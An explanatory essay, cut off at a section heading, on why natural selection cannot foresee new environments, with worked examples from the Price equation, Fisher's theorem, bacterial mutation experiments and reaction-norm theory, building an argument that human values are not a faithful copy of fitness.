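# Why natural selection cannot foresee new environments, and what follows for human values

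## Selection, fitness and the argument in outline

Natural selection is the process by which some inherited traits become more common in a population, and others rarer, because the individuals that carry them leave different numbers of descendants. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which tend to have long legs too. Over enough generations and enough traits, this process can produce something as intricate as an eye without a designer.

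A trait spreads in this way because it helped ancestors reproduce where and when they lived. Biologists often summarize this by saying that evolution has no foresight. The saying is right, but it combines two different claims. Human desires are also partly products of selection, so a desire that reliably led to children in one way of life may not do so in another.

### What selection needs

Natural selection acts on heritable variation, meaning differences between individuals that their offspring tend to inherit. Scars do not count, because children do not inherit them. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation, within one population, that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. If the heritability of height is 0.4, and the people who have children are on average 10 centimetres taller than the population mean, their children will be about 4 centimetres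 taller than that mean, other things equal. Heritability describes a trait in a particular population and its circumstances, not the trait in general. Genes give humans two legs, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero, since nearly all the differences come from accidents.

Fitness is reproductive output in a stated environment. Absolute fitness is the output itself, such as the average number of offspring that a type leaves. Relative fitness compares that output with the output of others, usually the population average. As *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* explains, absolute fitness bears on whether a type will die out, and relative fitness on whether a new mutation will take over. A type may steadily gain share in a population even as that population heads towards extinction.

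"Environment" needs some care as well. For this argument it is a mixture of conditions, each with a frequency. Take an annual plant with two heritable types (the numbers are invented). Shallow-rooted plants leave 3 offspring on wet ground and 1 on dry ground, while deep-rooted plants leave 2 on either. If 80% of seeds land on wet ground, the shallow-rooted type averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 offspring, against 2 for its rival. For organisms that reproduce asexually, the standard rule, as *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives it, is

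p′ = p × w / w̄

where p is a type's share of the population now, p′ its expected share in the next generation, w its fitness and w̄ the population's average fitness. If the two types start level, the average is 2.3 and the shallow-rooted share goes from 50% to about 57%. Reverse the mixture, so that only 20% of seeds land on wet ground, and the same share falls to about 41%.

Now add salty ground, on which the shallow-rooted type would leave no offspring and the deep-rooted type fifty. If no seed has ever landed on salt, that condition has a frequency of zero, and zero times fifty adds nothing to anybody's average. (Where whole seasons differ, and not patches of ground, growth multiplies from year to year and the right average is a geometric one. A season that never comes still drops out of it.)

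Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, in this case root depth and offspring number. It is positive if high values of one go with high values of the other, and negative if high values of one go with low values of the other. The same plants show a negative covariance on the mostly wet field and a positive one on the mostly dry field. The Price equation uses covariance to describe exactly how a trait's average changes.

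A count of an individual's own offspring leaves out its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness to account for these effects. It is the individual's own reproduction, excluding the part due to others' help, plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, with each effect weighted by relatedness. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so a bird that gives up one chick of her own so that her sister can raise three more increases her inclusive fitness by half a chick (3 × ½ − 1).

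In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements for evolution by natural selection to three conditions. Individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Different forms survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the last condition is stronger than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction. Lewontin's 1978 restatement requires only that the variation in traits be heritable, so the conditions become variation, heredity and differential reproduction.

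They make a good summary, but as a definition they have gaps. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every cell leaves two offspring, but the fast type takes over because it multiplies by 2 each day and the slow type by only about 1.41. The philosopher Samir Okasha found a different gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Tall parents may on average have both more children and taller children, while the population stays the same height. This happens if the tall parents with large families are not the ones whose children take after them. Okasha therefore requires one covariance instead of two, between a parent's number of offspring and the average trait of those offspring.

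### Two claims about foresight

Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from. Godfrey-Smith notes that selection could act on variation already biased towards useful traits, although selection would then explain less of the result. So the claim that mutation is blind is not part of the definition of selection and needs its own evidence.

Foresight here means that represented or expected future conditions causally influence what is chosen now. A plant breeder uses foresight if she reads a flood forecast and therefore keeps a salt-tolerant strain that yields less this year. The claim that evolution lacks foresight means that future need neither causes mutations to arise nor causes selection to retain variants.

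The classic evidence on mutation comes from bacteria. When a virus attacks a culture, the liquid clears as the cells die, but some hours later it often turns cloudy again with resistant bacteria. Either the virus made a few of the cells resistant, or a few were resistant already. Testing the survivors cannot show which, because their offspring are resistant either way. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, realised that the two explanations predict different amounts of variation in the number of resistant bacteria across parallel cultures.

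If contact with the virus produces resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant. The number of resistant cells per culture should then follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. If mutations happen while the culture is growing, the number depends heavily on how early they occur. A mutant with ten doublings left can leave 1,024 resistant descendants, while one with two doublings left leaves 4. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, use these figures to explain the occasional "jackpot" culture with many resistant cells. Most cultures should contain few or none, and the variance should be far larger than the mean.

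Luria and Delbrück first checked that their counting was reliable. Ten samples from a single culture of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, gave a mean of 51.4 resistant colonies with a variance of 27, roughly what they would expect from sampling error. Separate cultures varied far more. In one experiment they grew 87 small cultures from tiny starting populations and tested each culture whole. Twenty-nine had no resistant bacteria and four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431.

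They also used the empty cultures to estimate a mutation rate. If mutations occur independently, averaging m per culture, the share of cultures with none should be e^(−m). Here it was 29/87, or 0.33, so m is about 1.1. With some 240 million bacteria in each culture, that comes to roughly one mutation per 300 million cells per division cycle. The scatter was, if anything, wider than the theory predicted, which they attributed to an excess of early mutations.

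They were right to claim the result only for their own bacterium and virus. Greenspan and Kukan cite estimates that about half of bacteria have CRISPR-Cas systems, which store fragments of an invading virus's DNA, so that daughter cells inherit an immunity their ancestor acquired. The 1943 strain happened to lack a working system. CRISPR-Cas is an exception to the rule that heritable changes arise independently of the environment, but it does not involve foresight, because it records a virus that has already arrived.

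The statistical argument was indirect. Nine years later, Lederberg and Lederberg (1952), in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants*, showed the same thing almost by eye. They grew a film of *E. coli* on a plate without any virus, pressed sterile velveteen onto it, and used the cloth to stamp the same pattern of cells onto several plates coated with virus. If the virus caused resistance, the surviving colonies should have appeared in different places on each copy. In several experiments, at least half of them, and often nearly all, appeared at matching spots, so the resistant families must already have been at those spots on the original plate.

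They then went back to the original plate, took cells from a spot identified from the copies, grew them and repeated the procedure. Each round enriched the resistant cells about a hundredfold. After about four rounds they had pure resistant strains whose ancestors had never been exposed to the virus, and these strains stayed resistant for about 100 more generations. Six rounds of the same method produced bacteria resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin without any exposure to the drug.

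Mutation rates still vary. Bacteria mutate faster under stress, through responses reviewed in *What is mutation?* (2019), and some stretches of DNA mutate more than others. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported that mutations in this small weed are rarer in essential genes. But Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, could confirm only 160 of the 4,322 filtered mutations with a conventional method and attributed the main findings to sequencing and analysis errors. In their *Author Correction* (2023), Monroe and colleagues admitted a coding error in one dataset but denied that sequencing errors alone explain that dataset's pattern. Radrizzani and Hurst (2026), in *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, found no protection of essential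 genes in *E. coli* or yeast. Even if Monroe and colleagues are right, such a bias would protect genes that have long been important, but it would not supply the mutations that a new environment will require.

The claim about retention rests on the arithmetic of selection. Every quantity on the right-hand side of the rule for the plants' shares belongs to the present generation. Suppose the sea will flood the field in ten generations, and 1% of the plants carry a variant that tolerates salt but leaves them with 5% fewer offspring. By the time the water arrives, their share will have fallen to about 0.6%. If any are left, they will then spread quickly. But selection will not have favoured them before the flood, whereas the breeder with the forecast would have protected them all along.

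Selection favours a variant with a delayed advantage only once that advantage appears. This is consistent with Lewontin's 1978 wording, which allows that variants may differ in offspring "either immediately or in remote generations". For example, a variant that increases reproduction only in the grandchildren's generation spreads in that generation, provided that it has lasted until then.

### The argument in six steps

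The case about human values builds on these definitions.

1. Selection changes traits by their covariance with reproduction, in the environments where that reproduction takes place. This is a mathematical claim, and it holds once inheritance is accounted for. Which covariances exist in a given population is a matter of measurement.
2. Selection therefore shapes responses to conditions that a lineage has never met only as by-products of its effects on other things. The core of this is mathematical too: the salty ground had a frequency of zero. It also needs the empirical premise that mutation does not make good the gap.
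3. Where organisms seem to prepare for the future, they carry the record of conditions that recurred in the past. This is empirical, and the hard cases include experiments on evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce heritable variation that is useful to it.
4. The conditions of human life have changed faster than selection responds. This is an empirical claim about two speeds.
5. Human motives are past correlates of reproduction and have partly come apart from it. This is again empirical, and contraception is the usual example.
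6. Human values are therefore not a faithful copy of the criterion that produced them, which is relative genetic contribution to later generations. This step is partly philosophical. It depends on what counts as a value, and on what it could mean to copy the criterion of a process that has no aims.

A reader can reject one step of the argument and still accept others. Someone who thinks people still mostly behave in ways that leave them as many descendants as possible will reject the fifth step but may keep the first three. Another reader might reject the fourth and accept the sixth, arguing that wanting sex or sweet food was never the same as wanting descendants, even when it reliably led to them.

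## Covariance with reproduction, and whether selection maximises fitness

The rule for the plants' shares assumes a few distinct types that breed true. Most traits don't fit that assumption. Height, for example, varies by degrees, and children differ from their parents. In 1970 George Price published an equation that handles these cases too, and it takes only a few lines to derive.

### The Price equation

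Each parent in a generation has a trait value z and a number of offspring w, and Δz is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. In a sexual species, each child counts as half an offspring for each of its two parents. A bar over a letter, or an E in front of a bracket, means the average over all the parents.

A parent with w offspring adds w to the next generation's headcount and w × (z + Δz) to its total of trait values. The average trait among the offspring is therefore E(wz + w·Δz)/w̄. Subtracting the parents' own average, z̄, gives the change:

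Δz̄ = E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The covariance of w and z is by definition E(wz) − w̄z̄, the average of the products minus the product of the averages. Dividing it by w̄ gives E(wz)/w̄ − z̄, which is how the line above begins. So

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The covariance term is the change that would occur if every child were a copy of its parent. The transmission term is the average difference between children and their parents, counting each child once. It includes the effects of mutation and any bias in inheritance.

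Suppose that half of a population carries a heritable taste for sweetness (these numbers are invented, like those for the plants). Carriers have a z of 1 and everyone else has a z of 0, so the average of z is the carriers' share of the population. Carriers leave 2.2 offspring each and the rest leave 1.8, for a mean of 2. The average of offspring number times z is 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, and the product of the two averages is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The covariance is the difference, 0.1. Dividing it by the mean of 2 offspring gives 0.05. If children always inherit their parents' z, the carriers' share rises by that amount, from 0.50 to 0.55.

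In a changed environment, carriers leave 1.9 offspring on average and the rest leave 2.1. The covariance is now −0.05, and the carriers' share falls from 0.50 to 0.475. Only the taste's relation to reproduction differs between the two cases.

The transmission term can matter just as much. If one in ten of the carriers' children in the first environment fails to inherit the taste, the covariance term is still +0.05, but the transmission term is 0.5 × 2.2 × (−0.1)/2, or −0.055. The carriers' share therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.495, even though carriers had more children.

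As with the plants, every quantity here describes the parents who reproduced and the children they had. Even if the environment will change next year, the 1.9 and the 2.1 do not enter the calculation until parents have left that many offspring.

The same algebra also gives the single covariance Okasha asked for. If z′ is the average trait of a parent's offspring, the change in the population's average trait equals Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz). In his example of the tall parents, both terms are zero, so average height stays the same.

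### Robertson's theorem and the breeder's equation

To predict a response to selection, one needs some genetics. Each individual has a breeding value for a trait, which is the sum of the average effects of the genes it carries. A child's breeding value is on average midway between those of its parents, so for breeding values the transmission term vanishes and only the covariance is left:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, g)

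Here g is the breeding value and w/w̄ is relative fitness. This is the geneticist Alan Robertson's theorem that the response to selection equals the additive genetic covariance between the trait and relative fitness. ("Additive" means that it counts only the effects of genes that add up.) The theorem assumes that the environment's own effect on the trait stays the same. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, lists the genetic conditions behind a result of this kind: no mutation, no selection among eggs or sperm, and an equal chance for each of a parent's two copies of a gene to go to the child.

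The breeder's equation, R = h²S, is older and better known. R is the response, h² is the heritability, and S is the amount by which the parents, weighted by their numbers of offspring, differ from the population average. In the previous section's height example, h² was 0.4 and S was 10 centimetres, so R was 4 centimetres. In Price's equation, the covariance term for that example is +10 and the transmission term is −6, because the parents could not pass on everything that made them tall.

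The two rules agree if the trait itself is what affects reproduction, but otherwise they can give different predictions. In a flock of sheep where the heritability of weight is 0.3, suppose ewes that happen to find good pasture grow heavier and also bear more lambs, so that the mothers, weighted by number of lambs, are 5 kilograms above average. The breeder's equation predicts a gain of 1.5 kilograms. But if the genes for weight have no connection with how many lambs a ewe bears, Robertson's covariance is zero and the next generation will be no heavier.

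Selection favours a motive only if reproduction covaries with the genes behind it. A correlation between reproduction and the motive itself is weaker evidence of selection. For example, if people with a sweet tooth once had more children only because rich families could afford both honey and children, selection would not have favoured the taste.

### An equation that cannot be false

Matthijs van Veelen has argued in a series of papers since 2005 that biologists expect too much of the Price equation. The derivation above gives some support to this view, because it uses only the definitions of an average and a covariance and a record of who had which offspring. The equation would hold for any numbers, including made-up ones, so no observation could refute it. It also does not explain why the carriers of a taste have more children.

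The equation also cannot predict later generations on its own, because calculating the next generation's change requires that generation's covariance, which the equation does not supply. The covariance can also be zero while the population is evolving. Suppose that three equally common types have trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and leave 1, 2 and 1 offspring. The covariance is zero and the average stays at 2, although the middle type grows from a third of the population to half.

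The covariance can also be positive in a generation by luck, for example if lightning happens to kill more people without a sweet tooth than with one. Most biologists would not call that selection. Birch mentions that the biologist Alan Grafen uses a more complicated version of the equation that accounts for chance. A sensible reading of w is the expected number of offspring for a type in the given conditions.

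Defenders of the equation, including Andy Gardner and Steven Frank, reply that it is useful because it defines selection. Selection on a trait is the part of the trait's change that comes from its covariance with fitness, whatever the ecological causes of that covariance. On this view, the equation need not make predictions, just as the definition of speed need not predict how fast a car will go.

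I think both sides can be right here, as far as the present argument goes.

The critics are right that the Price equation cannot show which tastes or fears covaried with reproduction in the past, which only evidence can settle. But it does limit the possible explanations for foresight, as its defenders say. Anyone who believes that a population prepared for conditions it had not met must point either to an existing covariance with reproduction or to a bias in transmission. The bacterial experiments bear on the second possibility.

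### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Its simplest form follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so selection raises mean fitness by Var(w)/w̄. In the first sweetness example, each type's fitness is 0.2 away from the mean of 2, so the variance is 0.04 and the predicted rise is 0.04/2 = 0.02. Calculating the new mean directly gives the same result: 0.55 × 2.2 + 0.45 × 1.8 = 2.02.

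Because a variance cannot be negative, selection's own contribution to mean fitness cannot be negative either, but mean fitness can still fall if the environment changes. Suppose the environment changes just as the children grow up, so that carriers now leave 1.9 offspring and the rest leave 2.1. With carriers at 55%, mean fitness is 1.99, down from 2. Selection added 0.02, which is the only part Fisher's theorem describes, and the change of environment subtracted 0.03.

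For decades most readers took Fisher's fundamental theorem to describe the total change in mean fitness, and population geneticists found counterexamples. Fisher knew of such cases and constructed one himself in 1941. Price worked out in 1972 that the theorem describes only part of the change, and the mathematician Warren Ewens brought this reading to wider notice in 1989.

In a sexual species the partial change needs a more careful definition. The average effect of a gene variant on fitness, β, is roughly the change one would see on average after giving a random individual one more copy of it. Hold these average effects at their present values and let only the frequencies of the variants change, from p to p′. For a single gene, the change in mean fitness is then

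2Σ(p′ − p)β = σ²_A/w̄

where the sum runs over the variants and σ²_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness. The total change is 2Σ(p′β′ − pβ), which also depends on what the average effects have become by the next generation, β′.

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends the theorem as the central result of evolutionary biology. He divides the change in mean fitness into three parts. The first comes from changes in gene frequencies, with the genes' average effects on fitness held constant. The second depends on how mating combines genes into pairs. The third comes from changes in the fitness of each genotype, for instance because the weather or the competition has changed. He argues that only the first part counts as natural selection.

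He reworks a numerical example to show why. A gene has two variants, and the three possible pairs have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. They make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population, so mean fitness is 1. In one generation the better variant goes from 40% to 44%. Mean fitness rises by 0.0074 if mating is random and by 0.0220 if every individual fertilises itself. The rise is larger with self-fertilisation because it produces more pairs of identical variants, which are on average fitter than the mixed pair. Yet the same parents left the same numbers of offspring in both cases, and Fisher's partial change is 0.0114 in both.

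Mean fitness can also stay constant during selection. If limited space keeps the population at a constant size, individuals on average only replace themselves. The better variant still spreads as before, but competition increases as it does, which cancels the gain in mean fitness.

Grafen leaves out changes in the fitness of genotypes because they happen after selection has acted, and selection cannot foresee them. He calls selection "instantaneous" for the same reason. So the theorem can't independently prove that selection lacks foresight, because Grafen assumes this when deciding what the theorem should measure. For those who already accept that assumption, the theorem provides a consistent way to measure selection.

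Price was disappointed by his finding. He complained of a "shifting standard" of fitness, under which mean fitness always tends to increase but makes no overall progress, and he hoped for a theorem with a fixed standard. Grafen answers that biology has no such standard, because a new competitor or a mutation in a disease changes what counts as good design.

Birch accepts the mathematics but doubts that the partial change is the part due to selection. A gene's average effect often depends on how common it and other genes are. Selection changes those frequencies and therefore the average effects, so it causes some of the change that Fisher left out. In these cases selection cannot act without altering the genetic environment, which is a problem for reading the theorem as a description of selection in a constant one.

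Their disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect of selection. The theorem does not guarantee that mean fitness will rise on either view, and Grafen explicitly sets aside the question of maximisation.

### Four claims about maximisation

Biologists who study behaviour often go further and assume that selection produces animals that maximise their fitness. Most population geneticists doubt that this assumption is justified in general. Birch shows that "selection maximises fitness" can mean four different things.

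| | When the population has settled | While it is still changing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | The population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably pushes mean fitness up |
| Individual fitness | The population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every individual has the best feasible trait | Selection reliably pushes the population towards that point |

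The claims about mean fitness hold in simple models with one gene, random mating and fixed fitnesses that differ only in survival. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran showed that they can fail with two genes. In his model mean fitness falls under selection, and the population settles far from a peak. This happens because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. A gene that helped a parent may be combined with less favourable genes in the child, and selection depends only on how well the gene's present carriers survive and reproduce.

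Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard difficulty for the claims about individuals. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, two copies cause the anaemia, and people with no copy are vulnerable to malaria. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both variants in the population, so every generation includes people who don't have the best feasible trait. Even if everyone in a population had one copy, with random mating a quarter of their children would have no copy and a quarter would have two.

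This example is also a problem for an older project of Grafen's, which aims to justify treating animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness. He proved that, under certain assumptions, selection has nothing to act on if and only if every individual is doing as well as any feasible trait would allow. Birch accepts the proof, but the population of single-copy carriers meets that condition and then immediately moves away from it, so meeting the condition does not guarantee a stable equilibrium. The proof also does not show whether populations tend to reach the condition.

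Peter Hammerstein offered a more hopeful idea, comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. It may make several temporary stops that depend on genetic detail, but new mutations eventually get it moving again. At the last stop, individuals do as well as they can given what others are doing. For sickle cell, a mutation that protects against malaria without causing disease might take the population there. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who reached similar results, add that selection on the trait has to stay the same throughout this slow process. They expect a population that has recently colonised a new niche to be at one of the temporary stops.

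So even the best theoretical case for well-designed individuals holds only if conditions stay constant for a long time. Some traits do come close to maximising fitness among the feasible alternatives, and Birch suggests that biologists ask what past conditions made that possible.

### When selection lowers fitness

The clearest cases of decline arise when an individual's success depends on what others do. Grafen uses the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animals that contest a resource. Each animal starts with 5 offspring, the resource adds 2.5, and losing a fight removes 5. Two doves share the resource and gain 1.25 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource. Two hawks fight, and each loses 1.25 offspring on average.

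In a population of doves, everyone has 6.25 offspring. A single hawk among them would have 7.5, so hawks spread. As hawks become common, they meet each other more often, and the two types have equal numbers of offspring once half the population are hawks. At that point everyone averages 5.625 offspring, 10% fewer than when all were doves, although nothing outside the population has changed. At every step selection favoured the type that had more offspring at the time, and Fisher's partial change was positive throughout.

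(These are numbers of offspring before any limit on population size takes effect. If space is short, the average number that survive will be the same before and after.)

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) takes an example from a textbook by Douglas Futuyma and Mark Kirkpatrick, in which some plants in a species of bush that bears plenty of fruit evolve trunks. While these trees are rare, they shade the bushes around them and take their water and nutrients, which more than makes up for the resources spent on the trunk. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and still have to grow trunks, so they bear less fruit than the bushes did.

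In another of the textbook's examples, a bacterial population cycles between strains. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, and they kill off their competitors. When only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote take over. With no toxin around, making the antidote wastes energy too, so strains that make neither replace them. These bacteria have no protection, so making the toxin becomes an advantage again. Each strain is fitter than the one it replaces, but the strain at the end of the cycle is no better off than the one at the start.

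### Whether fitness is the target

Sotala generalises from such cases, arguing that evolution selects for particular traits, which keep changing, and that fitness only measures how strongly it is selecting for them at the time. He was responding to an argument about artificial intelligence, but his claim about biology can be judged separately.

His main illustration is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one and 16 have none. She breeds from the moths that look pale enough, which are all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. The variant's frequency rises from 0.6 to 0.675. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the variants' fitnesses are the average number of copies that each existing copy leaves, which is 45 for the pale variant and 32.5 for the dark one. But it would be odd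 to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness, because she wanted pale moths and the fitnesses measure how strongly she favoured them.

When birds do the choosing, the arithmetic is the same, so Sotala thinks the description should be too. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale, became mostly dark in places where soot had blackened the surroundings, and turned pale again when the air cleared. On his account, selection was first for paleness, then darkness, then paleness again, and saying that it was for fitness all along hides these reversals.

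A commenter on the essay agrees that fitness isn't fixed but thinks the two cases differ in what causes what. The breeder chooses a colour first and then arranges who reproduces. With the birds, the surroundings determine which moths survive to reproduce, and that determines which colour becomes common. Both reversals happened because moths that were harder to see left more offspring, so it is reasonable to call survival and reproduction the objective, even if the traits that serve it keep changing.

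The commenter explains the moths better. Someone who knew that birds eat the moths they can see could have predicted both reversals, but a list of the colours that selection had favoured so far would not have helped. For the same reason, Sotala overstates when he describes the favoured traits as chosen "at random". But he is right about what selection leaves in the animal. Decades of soot gave moths dark wings but no aim of matching whatever background came next, and the dark wings became a handicap when the air cleared.

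Selection has a criterion, relative genetic contribution to later generations, which applies afresh to each generation in the conditions it meets. Another commenter describes this as following fitness "locally, though not globally". In the sweetness example, this criterion raised the carriers' share by five percentage points in one environment and lowered it by two and a half in the other. Selection doesn't have an objective, if "objective" means a state that a process works towards and keeps as its target when conditions change. The breeder does have one, since she would go on choosing pale moths in a sooty town.

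## Responses to conditions that never occurred

A peppered moth's wings are the same colour on a sooty trunk as on a pale one. Most behaviour is more flexible. One mouse might forage for three hours on a cold night and six on a warm one, while a mouse with different genes might forage for four hours on both. A genotype's reaction norm is the rule that determines which traits or behaviour it produces in each environment.

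A reaction norm also covers conditions that no member of the species has ever experienced. When a mouse from an island without frost meets its first freezing night, its genes will partly determine how it responds. Selection has never acted on how these mice respond to freezing, so that response must have some other origin.

### A separate trait for each environment

In 1952 the geneticist Douglas Falconer pointed out that a trait measured in two environments can be treated as two traits that share some of their genes. *Genotype-Environment Interaction and the Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity* (Via and Lande, 1985) built a theory of selection on this idea. If z(e) is the trait as it appears in environment e, an animal's weight on rich pasture and its weight on poor pasture are two traits, z(rich) and z(poor), even if each animal only lives on one of them.

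Some genes raise both weights, some affect only one, and some raise one while lowering the other. The genetic covariance G(e₁, e₂) measures how much breeding values for the two traits vary together. The genetic correlation is this covariance rescaled to run from −1 to +1. A correlation of +1 means the same genes affect weight in the same way in both environments, so the two weights are really one trait. Researchers can estimate these quantities by raising siblings in different environments and comparing families.

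Suppose that each individual lives in one environment, that a share f(e) of the population lives in environment e, and that survivors from everywhere mate at random. If W̄e is mean fitness in e, mean fitness overall is

W̄ = Σ f(e)·W̄e

The selection gradient, β(e), is how steeply relative fitness rises or falls with z(e), other measured traits held constant. (The previous section used the letter β for the average effect of a gene variant, which is a different quantity.) In this model it equals the slope of ln W̄ against the average of z(e). Since z(e) appears only in environment e, it affects only one term in the sum, and the slope comes out as

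β(e) = f(e)·(W̄e/W̄)·∂ln W̄e/∂z̄(e)

The last factor is roughly the proportional change in fitness within e for each extra unit of the trait. The first two factors multiplied together give the weight on that change. Suppose 90% of a population lives on good ground and averages 2 offspring, while 10% lives on poor ground and averages 1. Mean fitness is then 1.9. Good ground gets a weight of 0.9 × 2/1.9, or about 0.95. Poor ground gets 0.1 × 1/1.9, or about 0.05, which is about half its share of the population.

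Via and Lande derive this formula for what they call hard selection, in which habitats whose residents do well contribute more individuals to the next generation. Under soft selection, each habitat contributes a fixed share, for instance because it has a fixed number of nest sites, so the middle factor drops out and the weight is just f(e). In both cases f(e) multiplies everything else, so β(e) is zero if e never occurs, just as the salty ground added nothing to the plants' averages.

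The full model also assumes a large population, weak selection, normally distributed traits, and genetic covariances that stay about the same as the trait averages change. *Evolution of genetic variability in a spatially heterogeneous environment* supports the assumption about covariances, except where genetic correlations are extremely high or the environment often disturbs the population. Even without these assumptions, direct selection on responses to conditions that never occur is zero. As Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) write in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, selection "only discriminates between phenotypes that are expressed".

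Temperature and many other conditions vary by degrees within a single life. Gomulkiewicz and Kirkpatrick (1992), in *Quantitative Genetics and the Evolution of Reaction Norms*, helped to extend the theory to such cases by treating the whole reaction norm as a curve. Kingsolver and Gomulkiewicz (2003), in *Environmental Variation and Selection on Performance Curves*, used this approach for caterpillars of the cabbage white butterfly, whose body temperature in a Seattle garden often varies by 20 to 25 °C within twelve hours. If growth at each temperature adds to the logarithm of fitness, the gradient is

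β(T) = L·c(T)·f(T)

where L is the length of the period, f(T) is the share of time at temperature T (strictly, a density), and c(T) is how much a given growth rate at that temperature is worth. Again, a temperature that never occurs gets no weight.

If only total growth matters, c(T) in the formula is the same at every temperature, and the strength of selection on growth rate at each temperature depends only on how much time the caterpillars spend there. Selection should then be strongest in the cool hours, when they barely grow. It should be weaker above 28 °C, because those temperatures made up less than 20% of the caterpillars' time, even though they contributed up to half of their growth.

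To compare this with real selection, Kingsolver and Gomulkiewicz's group measured the growth of a few hundred caterpillars in the laboratory at five temperatures from 11 to 35 °C, then moved them to collard plants outdoors. In August 1999 the garden was below 23 °C for three-quarters of the time and never averaged above 29 °C. Caterpillars that had grown relatively fast at 11 °C became heavier pupae, and in this species heavier pupae become adults that lay more eggs. The group found no significant selection at the higher temperatures. These results fit the model loosely, although the estimates for 29 to 35 °C were slightly negative and the simple model predicts values near zero. The group calls the data preliminary.

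### Where an untested response comes from

Call an environment that has never occurred e*. Selection can still change z(e*), because some of the genes that will act in e* also act in environments that do occur. Change in a trait that was not itself selected, through genes it shares with a trait that was, is a correlated response. For e* it is the only kind of response to selection there is:

Δz̄(e*) = Σ G(e*, e)·β(e) + drift

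The sum runs over the environments that occur, and drift is random change from having a finite number of parents. New mutations can also shift the average, but the bacterial experiments give no reason to expect a shift in a useful direction. None of these terms depends on what would be useful in e*.

Invented numbers for the island mice can show how this works. Suppose that every night is 20 °C and that each mouse's foraging time follows a straight line, equal to *a* hours at 15 °C and changing by *b* hours for each 5 °C increase. The genetic variance is 0.3 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, and the two vary independently. At 20 °C, each extra hour of foraging raises relative fitness by 10%, a gradient of 0.1.

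| Night temperature | Genetic covariance with foraging at 20 °C | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C (every night) | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | +0.05 hours |
| 15 °C (never) | 0.3 | +0.03 hours |
| 0 °C (never) | 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.3 | −0.03 hours |

After 50 generations at these rates, the mice would forage an hour and a half longer at 15 °C and an hour and a half less at 0 °C, though the island has never had either temperature. Foraging would fall at 0 °C because some of the genes that selection favours at 20 °C make mice respond more strongly to temperature, so that they forage more in the warm and less in the cold.

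This change will harm the mice if they need more food in freezing weather, but it will save some of them if frost kills mice that leave the nest. The −0.03 is the same in both cases, so a biologist who raised mouse families in a cold laboratory could measure the covariance and predict the change without knowing which is true.

Drift is smaller than the correlated response here. The genetic variance of foraging at 0 °C is 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.1, so in a population with an effective size of 10,000, drift would typically change the average by √(2.1/10,000), or about 0.014 hours, in a generation. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate. Over many generations, these random changes partly cancel, while the correlated response accumulates for as long as selection at 20 °C continues.

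Via and Lande's model includes a similar case, in which no animals move between two habitats. Each population carries genes for a trait that it would show only in the other habitat. Selection never acts directly on this hidden trait, which changes only by correlated response, as a side effect of selection on the trait the population does show. Via and Lande therefore conclude that such populations will not reach the best trait for both habitats.

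Other biologists treat flexibility as a trait in its own right. Nicoglou (2015), in *The evolution of phenotypic plasticity*, contrasts Via and Lande's view with that of Samuel Scheiner and Richard Lyman, who thought that flexibility evolves independently of the trait it affects. Even if selection could act directly on the mice's b, as this view implies, b would affect reproduction only through what mice do on nights that actually happen. On an island where it is always 20 °C, a mouse with a steep line and a mouse with a flat one leave the same number of offspring if their lines cross at 20 °C.

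### Conditions that are merely rare

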